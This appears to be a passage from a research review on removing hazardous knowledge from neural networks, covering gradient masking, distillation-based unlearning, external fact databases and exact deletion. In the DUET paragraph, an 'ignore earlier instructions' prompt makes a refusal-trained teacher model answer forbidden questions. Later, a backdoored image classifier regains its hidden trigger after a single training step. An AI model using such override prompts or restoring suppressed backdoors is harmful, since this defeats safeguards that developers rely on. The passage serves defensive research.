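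The SGTM model also never learned biology well. Before deletion, its biology loss was what ordinary training would reach with 85 percent less compute, so part of its slow relearning may reflect how little it had learned. With a looser version of the method, this penalty was 30 percent before deletion and 88 percent afterward, compared with about 95 percent for filtering. The researchers did not report a relearning test for that version. Such a test would be better evidence of whether a model can learn a subject well in one part of its network and then lose it.

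SGTM controls learning from the start and is less effective on a model that already has the knowledge. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes an attempt to move hazardous knowledge from a pretrained mixture-of-experts model into new experts that developers can delete. With gradient masking alone, the model still scored 68.4 percent on WMDP after the deletion. Masking stops new examples from changing the old experts but does not remove the knowledge already stored in them. The full method also makes the old experts forget the topic and directs it to the new ones, but it still needs a cleanup step after the deletion.

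### Copying behaviour into a fresh network

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's outputs reveal what its weights still hold. They trained one 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then used distillation, training two student models to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights, and both learned to imitate the oracle almost perfectly.

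When the researchers trained all three on Korean, the student that had started as the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the others. The student with random starting weights relearned at about the same rate as the oracle. A second experiment, with multiplication and division as the unwanted skills, had the same result.

The students had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, so the difference must come from their starting weights. This is strong evidence that a model can keep traces of knowledge that don't show in its behaviour. The traces could be one intact copy of the knowledge, several copies, or features that make Korean easier to learn.

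An oracle is rarely available, so Lee and colleagues also used unlearned models as teachers. Relearning was substantially slower after these models were distilled into fresh networks than after unlearning alone, and sometimes almost as slow as in a model trained on filtered data. Distillation copies the teacher's outputs rather than its weights, so it cannot transfer knowledge that has no effect on those outputs.

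Training a fresh network is expensive. A cheaper version, UNDO, damages the unlearned model's weights *θ* and then repairs the model by distillation. The damaged weights are

*θ*′ = (1 − *α*)*θ* + *αβN*,

where *N* is random noise, *β* sets its strength and *α* sets the overall amount of damage. With *α* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.1, each weight shrinks to 40 percent of its value and gains a little noise. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as full retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80 percent of the compute.

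If the hidden knowledge were stored in an error-correcting code, it should survive damage up to a threshold and then disappear. For Korean, resistance to relearning instead grew roughly in proportion to *α*. For arithmetic, resistance clearly improved only when *α* was at least 0.55, which looks more like a threshold. But greater damage also requires longer distillation, which changes the weights further, so these curves do not isolate the effect of the damage.

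UNDO was less impressive on a pretrained model. In tests on Gemma-2-2B with the WMDP questions, it lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about 5 points, and other methods achieved a similar balance between forgetting and retention. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled for too short a time, using text equal to only 0.015 percent of the original training data.

*DUET* (2026) uses distillation to make the effect of a prompt permanent in a student model. The teacher is a model prompted to refuse questions about Harry Potter. When a further prompt told both models to ignore earlier instructions, the teacher's score on the forbidden questions rose from 4.5 to 37.6, while the student's rose only from 6.0 to 7.3. This shows that the student resists such prompts, but it does not test how quickly the student would relearn the forbidden knowledge.

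### Knowledge in a known place

Another way to control storage is to keep facts outside the main network. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) introduced models that look facts up in a database. During training, the loss ignores the values they look up, so training does little to make the models memorize them.

In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) deleted facts from the databases of such a model and asked it about them over 12,000 times. With lookups switched off, the model gave the deleted answer in only 0.11 percent of cases. With lookups on, the result depended on whether the database had extra entries that led to the same answer under other names, such as one linking "Seat of Government" to Washington, D.C. Before deletion, the model answered about 33 percent of questions correctly with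 or without the extra entries. After deletion, it still answered 13.6 percent correctly with them and 3.7 percent without them.

This experiment tests redundancy directly because only the number of routes to the answer changed, while the model and the deletion procedure stayed the same. But the redundancy was in a database, so the result does not show that ordinary training creates similar redundancy in the weights.

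Facts can also be stored in a known part of a network. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) used a one-layer transformer whose facts about books and authors were all in a single MLP. To edit them, the researchers trained a new MLP on the corrected facts and swapped it in. When a tenth of the facts were changed, this method scored 0.999 on a combined measure of efficacy, paraphrasing and specificity, compared with 0.550 for AlphaEdit. The swap leaves no old version of the facts for later layers to retrieve.

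Removal can be exact even when information is spread out. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, built image classifiers whose weights come from formulas instead of gradient training. Fixed filters, designed before the researchers used any images, turn each image into a vector **φ**. The readout is

*W* = (*G* + *λI*)⁻¹*B*,

where *G* is the sum of **φφ**ᵀ over the training images, *B* is the sum of **φy**ᵀ, **y** encodes an image's label and *λ* keeps the weights from growing too large. To delete an image, the researchers subtract its terms from both sums and calculate *W* again.

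A case with one feature shows why this is exact. Suppose three examples have feature values 1, 2 and 3 and targets 2, 2 and 6. Then *G* = 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 and *B* = 2 + 4 + 18 = 24, so with *λ* = 1 the weight is 24/15 = 1.6. Deleting the third example leaves *G* = 5 and *B* = 6, which gives a weight of 6/6 = 1, the same as training on the first two examples alone.

The full system is harder to reverse because it also chooses *λ* and labels some images itself, and a deletion can change those choices. Bhattacharjee and colleagues calculate how far a deletion can move each score, and recheck only the choices whose scores were close enough for that shift to matter. The result matched retraining for all 2,400 deletion requests, up to rounding error.

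Each image can influence the whole readout, but the system can still delete it exactly because it can calculate what the image contributed, as in the memory system of *Kathleen Remembers*. Spreading information out therefore does not in itself prevent removal. But accuracy was low, at about 49 percent on CIFAR-10. Using features from a large pretrained network raised it to 98 percent, but the guarantee of exact deletion then did not cover the images that trained that network. The researchers did not test language models.

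They contrast this with an ordinary trained network that contained a backdoor, a hidden rule that made it misclassify any image with a certain mark. Editing the last layer reduced the backdoor's success rate from about 95 percent to 1.5 percent. A single training step on eight marked images and 120 clean ones then restored it to 97 percent, while the same step left a network that had never learned the backdoor at 1 to 2 percent. The layers before the edited one still detected the mark, so the backdoor could return without the network having stored a second copy of it.

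### The missing experiment

A decisive test would be to train matched models with different, controlled amounts of redundancy, measure each model's distance, and check whether that distance predicts self-repair, editing failure and relearning speed. No study appears to have done all of this, but some have done parts of it.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) measured redundancy in five small transformers that had to recall paired symbols. In each one, at least two components carried the information needed to interpret the question. Removing these components together made four of the five networks fall back on a single interpretation. The study did not vary the redundancy, and it did not test editing or relearning. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) uses a model's internal circuits to predict which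 examples will be hard to unlearn. Choosing examples rated as easy improved unlearning scores by 2.4 to 3.7 points, but the method does not count how many copies of the knowledge a model stores.

Dropout would be a poor way to control redundancy, because McGrath and colleagues found self-repair even in models trained without it. Gradient masking offers more control. Researchers could use it to reserve four groups of weights and teach the same invented facts to one, two or all four. Each group would learn with the other three switched off, so it could answer alone. All versions would need the same number of training examples and the same overall margin for the right answer. Otherwise, four full-strength copies would produce a stronger signal as well as more redundancy.

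With only four groups, there are 15 combinations to remove, so researchers could test them all and find the distance in groups exactly. They could then compare the versions on three measurements:

| Measurement | If distance matters | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Self-repair after removing one group | Increases with distance | Same in all versions |
| Success of an equally strong edit to one group | Falls with distance | Same in all versions |
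| Excess relearning speed after the same unlearning | Increases with distance | Same in all versions |

The three results need not agree. If the groups simply add their contributions, extra copies could protect a fact from an edit without producing self-repair, because no group would respond to the loss of another. The relearning test would have to retrain the model on some of the facts and measure how fast the others return, as Deeb and Roger did. If the others returned equally fast with one copy and with four, retraining would probably have reversed a suppression shared across the facts.

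Researchers could also compare distance in models trained on one wording of each fact with distance in models trained on three. If a shared encoding explains why paraphrases help, the three-wording models should have no more separate copies of each fact than the one-wording models, even though they were trained on each fact three times as often.
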